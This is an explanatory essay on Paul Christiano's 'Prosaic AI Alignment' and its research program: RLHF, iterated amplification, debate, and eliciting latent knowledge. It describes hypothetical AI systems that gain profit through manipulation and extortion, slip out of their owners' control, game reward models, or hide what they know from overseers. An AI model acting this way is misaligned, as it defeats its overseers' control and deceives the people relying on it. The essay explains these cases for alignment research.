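# Paul Christiano's "Prosaic AI Alignment" and the Research Program Built on It

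## What is prosaic AGI, and what problem did the essay see in it?

The computer scientist Paul Christiano published the essay "Prosaic AI Alignment" on his blog, *AI Alignment*, on 19 November 2016. It considers the possibility that engineers will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that humans do, by scaling up existing machine learning techniques. Christiano called such a system "prosaic AGI". He argued that nobody knew how to get one to do what people want, and that nobody would learn how just by building one, so researchers should work on this case first.

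Christiano had already co-written a paper that raised this worry. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), published in June of the same year, listed five practical research problems about accidents in machine learning, some of which start from giving a system the wrong objective. The essay extended that worry to systems more capable than their owners.

In November 2018 Christiano reposted the essay on the discussion site LessWrong and on the newly opened Alignment Forum, a sister site where only members can post. Shah (2018), in *Alignment Newsletter #31*, announced the forum's launch along with three series of essays. One was Christiano's series on iterated amplification, his proposal for training an AI under a human overseer assisted by copies of the AI. According to Christiano's *Iterated Amplification*, the first part of that series clarifies the problem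 that the method is meant to solve. The essay belongs to that part and discusses the problem at length, with very little about solutions.

### Neural networks, reinforcement learning and alignment

A neural network is a large mathematical function that turns an input into an output using many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Engineers train the network rather than writing its behaviour by hand. They choose a score, run the network on many examples, and use an automatic procedure called gradient descent to change each parameter slightly in the direction that improves the score.

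In reinforcement learning (RL) the network chooses actions, for instance in a game, and the score is a number called the reward. Write θ for the parameters and R for the total reward from one run. Each step of training then moves θ a little way in the direction that raises the average of R:

θ ← θ + α ∇E[R]

where α sets the size of the step. After enough steps the network has a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that earns high reward in the sort of situation it met during training. The catch for Christiano's purposes is that somebody has to supply R, over and over, in a form that a computer can use. Points in a game qualify, and so does money in an account. Good government does not.

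Christiano changed what he meant by "alignment" after publishing the essay. In *AI “safety” vs “control” vs “alignment”*, published the same day as the essay, Christiano (2016) ordered the three terms from broadest to most specific. There, "control" meant getting an AI to attempt the right thing, and "alignment" meant building an AI that shares human preferences. He changed his usage in 2017, and in April 2018 he published the definition that most discussion of his program now relies on: an AI is aligned with an operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants.

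The definition is about motive. Christiano compares an aligned AI to a human assistant who tries as hard as possible to help but still gets things wrong. If the assistant buys apples because they believe the operator likes them, but the operator prefers oranges, the assistant is aligned but misinformed. Better information would make the assistant more useful but no more aligned. Wei Dai, a regular critic on the forum, objected that this definition draws attention away from urgent problems, such as helping people understand their own values or protecting those values from manipulation by other AIs. Christiano conceded that he should not have used a definition to hint at which problems matter most, but he kept it so that he could discuss the problem of motive separately.

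The essay predates all this, and in it Christiano wrote more loosely of an AI that pursues "our values" or carries out "human wishes". The difference matters little here, because in 2016 nobody could write down a reward for either version.

### What makes an AGI prosaic

The essay uses "prosaic AGI" to mean a system that can replicate human behaviour and is built without any qualitatively new ideas about how intelligence works. Christiano sketched how this might be done. A large neural network might reproduce "fast" human cognition, roughly the judgements a person makes without deliberating. Engineers might get an architecture capable of human-level thought by coupling the network to simple mechanisms such as short-term memory, long-term memory and attention. They could then train that architecture with some variant of RL.

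Christiano thought this was plausible enough to plan for, putting the chance above 10%, but he did not claim it would happen. He took the possibility seriously because he knew of no convincing argument that it could not work, and because over the previous thirty years, learning algorithms with plenty of data and computing power had done surprisingly well against approaches that required their designers to understand how to think.

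If AGI turns out to be prosaic, then by definition it contains no undiscovered ideas, and researchers in 2016 could already describe in outline the system they would one day have to align. Christiano thought this removed an excuse people often gave for putting off alignment research, that nothing useful could be done until they knew what powerful AI would look like. He wrote that if researchers can already describe the system and still cannot make headway on aligning it, then they have a problem.

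### Profit, shareholders and the law

Christiano expected developers to use RL to train any prosaic AGI that went beyond human ability, because extending other training methods that far would take new ideas. The difficulty about R would therefore apply to such a system. RL was a general recipe for getting a system to score well on something a computer can calculate, but Christiano knew of no general recipe for getting a system to pursue what people care about.

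Christiano's example is a decentralized autonomous organization, a business run by software on behalf of its shareholders. If engineers used very powerful RL to train one to maximize profit, it might beat human firms at making and selling cheaper goods. It might also beat them at influencing government policy, or at extortion and manipulation, since these can also raise profits and the reward would be the same as for profits from honest trade.

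For a while this could go well. The shareholders may capture the value the organization creates as long as they keep effective control of the computing hardware and the reward signal. Humanity probably benefits as long as existing laws and institutions can restrain the organization, even if it reinvests everything it earns. Both conditions depend on the organization staying weaker than the people around it, which it would not do as AI improves. Its owners would then have no ready way to make it represent their interests, and nobody would have a ready way to govern a world full of such organizations. Christiano wrote that he felt pessimistic about human prospects in that world.

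The training in this story works exactly as intended. The harm arises because profit differs from what the shareholders, or anyone else, wanted profit for, so it requires neither a malicious machine nor a programming error. Christiano made the same point about simpler measures in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*. He said it is easy to train a system to bring visitors to a website, or to get users to press a button saying that the AI did well. If people hand society's decisions to such systems, society will keep getting better at producing clicks, with no matching improvement in its policies or in people's understanding of what they want.

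### Why not just hold the systems back?

People could refuse to let powerful RL systems act autonomously, or handicap them enough to stay in charge. Christiano took this option seriously, but thought it would leave the world in a precarious position.

Handicaps are hard to keep because they make an AI less useful. In the interview, Christiano imagined an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with physics that no human can follow. The people in charge can approve the design and see how things turn out, or they can refuse everything they do not understand and permanently give up many of the things the AI could do for them. Each refusal puts a cautious actor at a disadvantage against less careful competitors.

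So anyone can gain an economic advantage by skimping on an agreement to use only handicapped systems, and Christiano added that some people would prefer a world dominated by RL agents. If the unrestrained systems are powerful enough, a small number of defectors may rapidly overtake an honest majority. He compared AI in this respect to nuclear weapons. The danger grows if AI progress is surprisingly fast, if political relations are tense, if many separate groups are developing AI, or if there is a large "hardware overhang", meaning existing computing power that a new system could use immediately.

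Christiano had more in mind than the rivalry between states that the comparison with weapons suggests. He told 80,000 Hours that competitive pressure was in some sense the only reason there was a problem, and by this he meant the pressure in any situation where moving faster wins a larger share of resources. He thought that even without competitors, most people would want the wealth early and would deploy AI as soon as it was practical. He guessed that the problem would be perhaps a third as large without competition.

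Christiano saw two possible solutions. People could coordinate well enough to resist the pressure, or researchers could find methods that make an AI safe without making it less effective, so that nobody has a reason to defect. His technical work aims at the second. This is a demanding standard, because a method that produces a well-behaved but much weaker system still leaves people with a reason to defect.

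### No method was shovel-ready

Christiano said that the field had no "shovel-ready" ideas, meaning ideas specified well enough that someone could write the code. He gave two examples of appealing ideas that were still too vague to implement for a superhuman system. One is to have an AI infer what people want from how they behave (known as inverse reinforcement learning) and then try to satisfy those wants. The other is to have it understand instructions in ordinary language and carry them out. The first is difficult partly because behaviour reflects people's mistakes as well as their wishes, and an AI that learns from it has to tell the two apart. Christiano thought researchers would need some good new ideas before they even knew which experiments to run.

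Oddly, work on building the AI was further along than work on aligning it. An engineer in 2016 could write a program and say that it might produce superhuman RL, given enough computing power and a lot of tuning.

Chat systems now routinely carry out typed instructions, so the second of Christiano's examples no longer looks like a distant research project. But he wanted a way to train a superhuman system to pursue human values while acting on its own, which goes beyond obeying instructions on tasks that a user can check.

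Christiano thought that building prosaic AGI would not automatically supply the missing ideas. Developers would learn which particular approach worked, fill in many details about designing and training large models, and finally have some experimental data. He allowed that researchers might work several times more efficiently with the system in front of them, but he did not expect that to take them from having no idea how to proceed to understanding the problem. His argument again relies on the definition of prosaic AGI, since a system that involves no new insight into intelligence would not provide any to alignment researchers. This seems to me the weakest step in the essay, because experiments on a working system can produce ideas that weren't needed to build it.

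Christiano assumed that if prosaic AGI arrived tomorrow, before there was an alignment method, people would mostly hold their systems back while researchers finished developing one. Despite his pessimism about the autonomous organizations, he wrote that this "would probably be OK". But he also thought it carried an unreasonably high chance of really bad outcomes. He could think of few ways in which humanity might irreversibly spoil its future, and a significant risk of one of them made him extremely unhappy.

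### Turner's objection

Christiano wrote in the essay that there was no way to use RL to implement human wishes, as opposed to optimizing some easily calculated reward signal. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who posts as TurnTrout, later challenged this in the comments under the forum copy. He argued that reward changes a system's thinking during training but is not what the trained system aims at. He therefore asked why wisely chosen rewards should not produce a mind that does implement human wishes.

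The training rule given earlier shows what he meant. R appears in the procedure that adjusts θ, but the rule doesn't require the finished network to have a desire for R, or even a notion of it.

Christiano agreed with that much. He wrote that RL on a measurable reward finds a policy that earns a lot of reward in situations like those of its training, but that the policy need not be trying to earn it. He had made a similar point in 2018, when he said that evolution optimized humans for reproductive fitness, yet it would be wrong to say that humans are out to maximize it. But he denied that this amounts to a method. Nobody knew how to pick the rewards that would produce the right kind of mind, and he saw a "huge gap" between saying that rewards have unpredictable effects on a system's thinking and saying that people can use them to implement their wishes. Turner then decided that he had probably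 misread the sentence. He had taken it to mean that no practical way could be found, and he agreed with the weaker claim that nobody yet knew one.

The weaker claim is enough for the essay's argument, but the exchange does change how one should picture the autonomous organization. Training for profit might produce a system that wants profit, or one with another aim that coincided with profit during training and later diverges from it. Turner also asked why it mattered that the shareholders keep control of the reward signal. If the system wants reward, the shareholders control something it wants. Otherwise, they can only use the signal to retrain it, which is useful until the system can stop them. The shareholders are no safer on Turner's account, and it is harder to predict what the system would try to do.

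### Two senses of "prosaic alignment"

People read the essay's ambiguous title in two ways. Christiano meant the alignment of prosaic AI, including superhuman systems. Others later used "prosaic alignment" more loosely for any practical alignment work on current models, as if "prosaic" described the research rather than the AI.

AISafety.info's *What is prosaic alignment?* keeps to the original definition, under which research assumes that existing techniques are enough for AGI. It notes that such research is therefore often concrete and empirical, with researchers trying out their proposals on existing systems. It is easy to see how people came to use the phrase for the experiments alone. *Real AGI*, an essay on how to define advanced AI, reflects this narrower use when it contrasts treatments of "aligning superintelligence" with "prosaic alignment work", as though these were different subjects.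 (Superintelligence is AI much better than humans at almost everything.) The word "prosaic" is also awkward because every technique becomes prosaic once it stops being new. Forum users were joking about this in December 2025, and one proposed putting a date in front of the term.

The looser sense leaves out Christiano's focus on superintelligence, as an exchange on the forum shows. One participant remarked that if superintelligence never happens, prosaic alignment is the only kind. Another answered that Christiano's whole program was about aligning superintelligence, and that "prosaic" had never meant "dumb", since he expected current techniques to scale to very high levels of capability. The first argued that the term also covers weaker systems, because whatever aligned a future superintelligent GPT-17 with RL would probably work on GPT-3 with RL too.

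That may well be right, but the reverse does not follow. Christiano told 80,000 Hours that the goal is easy to state for a weak AI, because it should do something that looks good to the person overseeing it. When an AI is much smarter than its overseer, looking good is no longer enough, and even saying what the right behaviour would be becomes hard. Christiano set out to deal with systems whose behaviour people can no longer check. Someone who takes prosaic alignment to mean work on today's models will mistake a better-behaved chatbot for the program's success, or wrongly complain that the program ignores superintelligence.

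## Why start with prosaic AGI, and were the essay's forecasts right?

Morgan S (2026) called Christiano's essay a foundational text of AI safety in a tenth-anniversary retrospective, also titled *Prosaic AI alignment*, and said that people had forgotten the original arguments. Those arguments are mostly about priorities. Christiano wrote that prosaic AGI should probably be the largest focus of alignment research, although he claimed only that the chance of anyone building it was above 10%.

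### Working before the system exists

Christiano claimed that the alignment problem was nearly as tractable in 2016 as it would be once someone had built a prosaic AGI. Building one would settle many engineering details, such as the network's architecture and the exact training procedure, but the alignment proposals of the time hardly depended on these. A plausible method that worked under even one set of guesses about the details would have been a big accomplishment, and researchers could then have studied how much the method depended on those guesses.

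He also considered the worst case for this view, in which each possible design needs a completely different alignment method. He wrote that even then, knowing the details in advance would speed up the work by a factor of at most 1/p, where p is the probability of the most likely design.

Suppose AGI will have one of three architectures, A with a probability of 50%, B with 30% and C with 20%, and that work on one is useless for the others. A researcher who doesn't know which is coming does best to work on A, which has a 50% chance of being useful. Knowing the answer would raise that chance to 100%, a factor of 2. In practice the factor would be smaller, because some of the work on A would help with B or C. The factor also cannot exceed the number of possibilities, since the most likely of n options has a probability of at least 1/n. Christiano thought the details most likely to matter were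 large-scale choices of architecture, where the options are fairly few.

A reader of the forum copy objected that the formula should use the probability of the *least* likely possibility. A whole field does not bet everything on A. If it divides its effort in proportion to the probabilities, the share that turns out to be relevant is on average

0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38

Knowing the answer would make all of the effort relevant, increasing relevant effort by a factor of 1/0.38, or about 2.6. If C comes true, the factor is 5, because only 20% of the effort would otherwise have been relevant.

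Christiano replied that he was imagining the first hour of work that anyone puts in. That hour is best spent on A, and not knowing which scenario will arrive halves its expected value. He accepted that with bad luck the actual impact could be radically lower. In the example, someone who worked only on A has achieved nothing if C arrives. The reader maintained that a group would still spread its work to limit the risk.

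The difference between 2 and 2.6 matters little to the decision whether to start early. Christiano guessed that a person in 1990, if forced to say what prosaic AGI would look like, could have put 20–40% on the cluster of designs Christiano had in mind in 2016. If that cluster was also the person's top guess, the bound gives a factor of 2.5 to 5 for starting 26 years earlier. Even a factor of 5 is a poor reason to wait for decades. A more serious weakness is that the calculation measures only wasted effort. It assumes that the true design is on the list and that researchers can make progress on it before they have anything to experiment with.

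### If AGI turns out differently

Christiano expected the work to be useful even if nobody builds prosaic AGI, because whatever AGI people do build will probably use many of the same techniques, and someone will have to deal with any alignment problems they cause. He also thought that working with a concrete model was one of the best ways to make progress, even for researchers who are sure that at least one big shift in thinking about AI is still to come.

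Early work would also look wasted if alignment turned out to be very easy. Christiano answered that researchers should then be able to solve the problem quickly, or at least find a candidate solution, and move on to other things. But his answer leaves out the case where the problem is easy only for people who have the system in front of them.

### Why early AGI gets extra weight

Timing is the main reason a scenario with a stated chance of "over 10%" could deserve the largest share of the work. Christiano guessed that an hour of alignment research is perhaps ten times as important if AI arrives within 15 years as if it arrives later. He called this a simple heuristic based on diminishing returns. If AGI is far off, many other people will presumably work on the problem before it arrives, so an hour spent now adds little.

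The table shows what a factor of ten does. The probabilities are invented for illustration.

| | AGI within 15 years | AGI later |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 20% | 80% |
| Value of an hour's work | 10 | 1 |
| Probability × value | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| Share of the total | 71% | 29% |

The unlikely early scenario accounts for most of the expected value. Christiano added that AGI is much more likely to be prosaic if it comes early, because there is less time for anyone to discover something new. If the chance that AGI is prosaic is 50% in the early case and 10% in the late one, then prosaic AGI has an overall probability of 18% but accounts for 39% of the value of the work.

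The result is sensitive to the factor of ten, which Christiano offered as a guess. If the factor is three instead, the early scenario's share falls from 71% to 43%.

### What the essay forecast

Besides the 10% figure, the essay makes one forecast about dates. Christiano wrote that if prosaic AGI is possible, there is a "significant chance" of broadly human-level AGI over the next 10–20 years. That period ends between November 2026 and November 2036, and the 15-year mark from the previous argument falls in November 2031.

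These are cautious claims. No single outcome can refute a probability of more than 10%, and "significant" has no number attached. Still, judging by the record, the possibility Christiano wanted people to take seriously has clearly become more likely.

### How capable is AI in late 2026?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks that AI can do. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a task's length is the time it takes skilled professionals, whom METR pays to do each task. METR then has an AI agent attempt the same tasks and fits a curve for the agent's chance of success at each length. The 50% time horizon is the length at which that chance is one half. It reflects how hard tasks are for humans, and the AI usually finishes them several times faster.

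*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure. It put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes and found that the best models' horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues) reported that the rapid gains were continuing but had become harder to measure. METR had warned in May that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and the November update added much longer tasks.

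AI's progress in mathematics has exceeded expectations even further. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers. Their median estimate was that AI would not solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. AI had proved one of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis, by late November 2026, about 28 years earlier than the median estimate. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers.

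AI has improved less at work that a computer cannot score. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations and to grade philosophical arguments. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models graded the arguments worse than humans did. This uneven progress fits the essay's account of RL, since a computer can calculate a reward for a proof or a program much more easily than for a choice of research direction.

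Ordinary work may also be harder for AI than METR's tasks, most of which involve software and come with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark-based estimates with data that OpenAI and Google had released on how their own staff use AI. The estimated length of task that a model completes 80% of the time was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Naam derived those estimates from a broader index of AI capability, so the gap does not measure an error in METR's own results. It is still a strong reason not to equate a 16-hour horizon with two days of any professional's work.

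Evidence from inside Anthropic points the other way. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Its main finding, as Cotra (2026) reports in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, is that capabilities progressed about twice as fast over the year to October as in the year before, and that AI is probably the main reason the faster pace continues.

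Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argues that AI must be speeding up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. Capabilities also depend on computing power for training, so if better methods have doubled the pace of progress, the methods themselves must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Finding better methods takes experiments as well as labour. If the two matter about equally, progress grows with the square root of labour, so AI must be speeding up labour by the square of two to three, or roughly four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up easy ideas sooner, which raises Cotra's very uncertain guess to about ten. Outsiders cannot check the finding behind this estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

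Together, these systems fall short of AGI because they cannot yet do roughly the full range of human intellectual work, but they are much closer to it than the systems of 2016. According to Zvi (2026), in *AI #195*, Christiano warned on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in November 2026 that AI capable of all remote work might arrive within a year. That would be near the start of the range he gave in the essay.

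### Did it take new ideas about intelligence?

Whether the essay was right about prosaic AGI depends on how AGI is built as well as when. Engineers built today's leading systems with three techniques that were not standard in 2016, and each was arguably a new idea.

Christiano's list of simple mechanisms that engineers might attach to a large network included attention. Researchers published the Transformer, a network design that uses attention, in 2017, a year after the essay. For each word in a text, it calculates how relevant the other words are and combines information from them according to those weights. *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain* (Henry, 2026) dates the whole field of language models from the Transformer paper, which may overstate how new the design was.

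In pretraining, gradient descent trains the network to predict the next word in an enormous amount of human writing by raising the probability it gives to the word that follows. The essay doesn't mention this method, but it imagines a network that reproduces quick human judgements, and predicting what people write is one way for a network to learn to do that.

In RL on reasoning, the model writes out steps towards an answer, and a program checks the result. The reward R might be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

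Christiano counted a technique as prosaic if its designers don't need to understand "how to think", and all three techniques meet that standard. Nobody had to work out how mathematicians think in order to train a system that proves theorems. In early 2025, Todd expected continued gains from pretraining, RL, more computation at the time of answering, and better software around the model. In October 2026, Todd found that all four had continued to produce gains.

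The standard is generous, though. In hindsight, people can describe almost any success in machine learning as known techniques plus adjustments, so this part of the forecast would have been hard to get wrong. The essay also did not suggest that text would be so important.

Model designs are still changing. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth", which lets it depart from the step-by-step thinking of most reasoning models. This architectural detail is hardly a new theory of intelligence, but it could matter a great deal for alignment, because a method that depends on reading a model's written reasoning fails if the model reasons elsewhere. Christiano's claim that alignment proposals depend only weakly on such details was more plausible when the proposals were too vague to rely on any of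 them.

### Did building the systems teach little about alignment?

Christiano did not expect that building prosaic AGI would fundamentally change the alignment problem. Language models are evidence against this forecast. A network trained on human writing already has a working grasp of ordinary instructions and of what people tend to value, which gives developers a starting point that the profit-maximizing organization in the essay lacked. The forum post *how hard a problem is alignment* argues that certain older worries do not apply to language models. Its author has lowered their estimate of the difficulty over the past half-decade, mainly because of these models' properties and progress in aligning them, but still considers only about 10–20% of the work done.

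Others also think well of present systems but are less confident about future ones. evhub (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a post adapted from a document for Anthropic's staff, calls most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about later ones. Halberstadt (2026), in *Why I support prosaic alignment*, writes that the AI that proved the Riemann hypothesis was aligned using only prosaic methods and did not cause much harm along the way, but doubts that these methods will work on a superintelligence that emerges from AI improving itself.

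So the essay was probably too pessimistic about what developers would learn, at least for systems whose work people can still check. This weakens the claim that the problem was nearly as tractable in 2016, because some of the most useful facts were not yet available. It weakens the essay's advice less, because researchers who had chosen to work on machine learning were well placed to learn from the intermediate systems that developers have had for years. The essay compares only research before prosaic AGI with research after it.

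### Byrnes's dissent

Steven Byrnes, an AGI safety researcher, thinks the system that will lead to AGI has yet to be invented. In *My AGI safety research*, a review published on 4 December, Byrnes (2026) attributes human intelligence to a large, fairly uniform learning algorithm centred on the cortex, the brain's outer layer. Byrnes considers this algorithm different from language models and more powerful than them. The 2025 edition says that nobody yet knows how the algorithm works, but that someone will eventually reverse-engineer it or reinvent something similar, and that this will lead to AGI and superintelligence.

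If Byrnes is right, AGI will not be prosaic, because it will depend on an idea about intelligence that nobody had in 2016 or has now. Language models' poor results on tasks that need judgement could mean that they lack something important, but a shortage of good rewards for such tasks would explain the results equally well. The models' rapid gains on other tasks also make it harder to be confident that they will stop short of AGI.

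Byrnes's view also does not contradict the essay's forecast, which left most of the probability open. If he is right, the case for starting with prosaic AGI depends more on Christiano's claim that alignment work would carry over to other kinds of AGI. Some of it might, since a brain-like system would also learn, and its designers would still have to make it learn the right aims. Methods that rely on a model having absorbed human writing would be much less likely to carry over.

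## What methods did the research program develop, and what have they achieved?

Christiano wanted methods that would leave nobody with a reason to deploy an unaligned system. Such a method has to work with whatever learning techniques end up producing AGI, because developers will not switch to a weaker technique for the sake of alignment. It has to keep working as systems improve, even after they become more capable than their overseers. And it has to add little enough overhead that an aligned system can compete with an unaligned one.

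*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) considers both how much a system costs to train and whether the finished system can do what competing systems can.

### Which ideas came before the essay?

Much of the program predates the essay. Christiano had already proposed an AI that estimates how highly a human overseer would rate each possible action after thinking carefully, and takes the action with the highest estimate. The overseer's judgement limits how well such an AI can act, so he suggested starting with a weak AI and an unaided person and strengthening both together.

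Christiano's post *capability amplification*, dated 2 October 2016, seven weeks before the essay, describes one way to strengthen the overseer: a person works with an AI to answer questions that the AI can't answer alone. For example, the AI may not know whether salt or sugar dissolves better in water. A person can ask it how much of each will dissolve in a litre, get the answers 360 grams and 2 kilograms, and conclude that sugar is about six times as soluble.

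The later papers on learning from human feedback (2017) and iterated amplification (2018) both cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, but neither cites "Prosaic AI Alignment". Christiano thought developers would probably arrive at training procedures like iterated amplification without reading anything he wrote. The essay explains why he thought this work should come first, but the work had already begun.

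### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

It is hard to write a formula for a good backflip, but most people can pick the better of two attempts. In June 2017, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, by Christiano, Leike and colleagues, used such choices in place of a reward formula. The paper credits the basic approach to other researchers, who had trained simpler systems on human ratings and comparisons for years. Its contribution was to make the approach work with large neural networks on much harder tasks.

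The method, now called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has three parts that run at the same time:

1. The AI acts in a game or simulation, and RL trains it to earn a high score from a second network, the reward model.
2. A person watches pairs of clips of the AI's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and says which clip is better.
3. Gradient descent adjusts the reward model so that its scores predict the person's choices.

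To turn scores into predictions, add up the reward model's scores for every moment of a clip. Call the totals R(A) and R(B) for clips A and B. The predicted probability that the person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

If the reward model gives clips A and B equal totals, the formula predicts a 50% chance that a person will pick A. If A totals 3 and B totals 1, the chance is 88%. If the person then picks B, training adjusts the reward model to give that choice a higher probability, which lowers A's total relative to B's. The difference between two chess players' ratings predicts who will win in the same way. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because they make careless mistakes even when one clip is plainly better.

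On eight simulated robotics tasks, training on 700 human comparisons worked nearly as well as RL with the true reward. Results were mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each. The AI beat one standard RL method at a driving game but never got past the first level of Qbert. The team also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons, made in under an hour.

Training on an Atari game took about $25 of computing and five hours of human labour, which would have cost about $36 at the US minimum wage.

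Christiano and colleagues also tested a variation in which they collected all the comparisons at the start of training, with a program standing in for the human. The reward model then learned only part of the goal. In Pong, the AI sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so it kept up the same volley endlessly. The reward model is itself an easily calculated proxy for what people want, and RL can find behaviour that the model rewards but people don't want. Collecting fresh comparisons throughout training prevented this in Pong, because an endless volley is easy to recognize as bad play, but this remedy fails once the overseer can no longer tell good behaviour from bad.

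### Iterated amplification

A person who cannot judge the work alone may be able to judge it with many assistants. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) turns this idea into a training method. A human expert answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones and giving these to copies of the current AI. The AI then learns to imitate the answers that the expert and the copies produce together. This improves the AI, and copies of the improved AI assist the expert in the next round.

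One of the paper's tasks amounts to this puzzle. Each of 64 lockers contains a slip with the number of another locker. Locker 5 contains 12, locker 12 contains 40, locker 40 contains 7 and locker 7 contains 31. If you start at locker 5 and follow four slips, where do you end up?

In the first round the AI is untrained, so the expert opens lockers without its help. The expert can follow two slips, and finds that they lead from locker 5 to locker 40, and from locker 40 to locker 31. After training on many such answers, the AI can answer any two-slip question by itself.

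In round two, the expert tackles the four-slip question by asking the AI where two slips from locker 5 lead. The AI answers 40. The expert then asks where two slips from locker 40 lead, gets 31, and gives that as the answer. The AI trains on many four-slip answers and learns to produce them directly, without splitting the question. In the next round it learns to follow eight slips, and after six rounds it can follow 64. In the actual experiments, these rounds run together into one continuous process.

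Christiano and colleagues tested amplification on five puzzles of this sort, including finding the shortest path through a network. The AI learned all five. At worst, it learned modestly more slowly than an AI trained directly on correct answers, and it used about twice the computation per question. Direct training took tens of millions of examples, while amplification needed the expert to show how to split a question only 6,000 to 24,000 times, depending on the puzzle.

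The expert in these experiments, however, was a short computer program, and the researchers already knew how to split every question. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that the results did not show whether people can split up interesting real tasks. They hoped people could do so for problems such as comparing two designs for a public transport system. A person could ask copies of the AI about construction costs, likely delays and the needs of different passengers, and then weigh the answers. Weighing them involves value judgements, which the AI would learn along with the facts.

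*Capability amplification* describes a harder case, in which a team has to write a good textbook on general relativity, but each member has only one day to work and has never seen calculus. No member can learn the theory in a day. The team would have to write correct sentences about a theory that none of them understood, and Christiano had no method for this.

Mistakes can also build up. If the AI gets 95% of two-slip questions right, an expert who needs two of its answers to solve a four-slip question will be right only about 90% of the time, unless the errors are caught. In the puzzles, the AI could learn to answer the easy questions almost perfectly before moving on to harder ones, but it might not reach that accuracy on questions about policy or science.

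### Debate

In *AI safety via debate*, published five months before the amplification paper, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed helping the human by having two AIs debate each other. Both AIs see a question and state their answers. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the AI that gave the most true and useful information. RL trains each AI to win. After training, people can use an AI's answer without holding a debate.

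In a debate about where to go on holiday, Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge didn't need to know about passports beforehand, because each side had a reason to bring up whatever the other left out. Debate depends on the claim by Irving and colleagues that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

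They supported the idea with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems require. Let H be a judge who can do only a modest amount of calculation, and let q be a yes-or-no question.

| Set-up | The answer is yes if | Class of problems |
|---|---|---|
| The judge works alone | H(q) accepts | P |
| One AI offers an argument x | some x makes H(q, x) accept | NP |
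| A second AI replies with y | some x makes H(q, x, y) accept for every y | Σ₂P |
| The exchange continues for many rounds | the first AI can win against every reply | PSPACE |

P contains problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP contains problems whose solutions it can check quickly. PSPACE contains problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. In theory, debate lets a judge who can only solve problems in P settle any question in PSPACE. Complexity theorists believe PSPACE is much larger than NP, so these include questions far beyond the judge's own ability.

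Irving and colleagues illustrated this with counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice lies about how many primes there are below a million. Bob asks for her counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. If these add up to her false total, at least one must be false too, and Bob points to a false one. They split that half in the same way, and after about 20 steps they reach a single number. The judge only has to add up a few figures and check whether one number is prime.

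The result assumes that both sides play perfectly. If Bob knows the total is wrong but can't find the false half, Alice gets away with the lie. Theorists have since revised the rules to deal with such problems. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) cites a 2025 version meant to stop a debater from hiding a flaw in a complicated argument.

The 2018 experiment was much more modest. The judge was a neural network that had to recognize a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. When the pixels were chosen at random, it was right 59.4% of the time. When two debaters who could see the whole image took turns choosing them, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one, the true digit won 88.9% of the time. With four pixels, the corresponding figures were 48.2% and 85.2%.

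These results depended heavily on requiring the liar to name a false digit in advance and stick to it. Without that requirement, the honest side won only 74.4% of the six-pixel games. No person judged the games, and the debaters picked pixels by computer search instead of being trained to pick them. The experiment showed that honesty can have an advantage in a simple game, but it provided little evidence about debates with human judges or arguments in words.

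### An AI that knows more than it reports

RLHF, amplification and debate all train a system to give answers that its overseer finds convincing. Christiano later founded the Alignment Research Center, where he worked on aligning future systems (Filan, 2021). In December 2021 the center described why convincing answers may not be enough, and called the problem "eliciting latent knowledge". In one example, an AI guards a diamond and can predict what the security camera will show. A thief steals the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the lens. The video looks normal, but the AI may have worked out what happened. Its developers want to train it to say truthfully whether the diamond is still there, using cases in which they know the answer. An AI that reports what it has worked out will get all these cases right, but so will an AI that predicts what a person watching the video would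 believe. The two give different answers only when people are mistaken, and in those cases people cannot supply the right answer for training.

### What has human feedback done for deployed models?

RLHF has had by far the most practical influence of the program's methods. It became a standard part of training chat systems, with people comparing two answers to the same request instead of two clips. Developers have since added variants in which an AI compares the answers using written principles.

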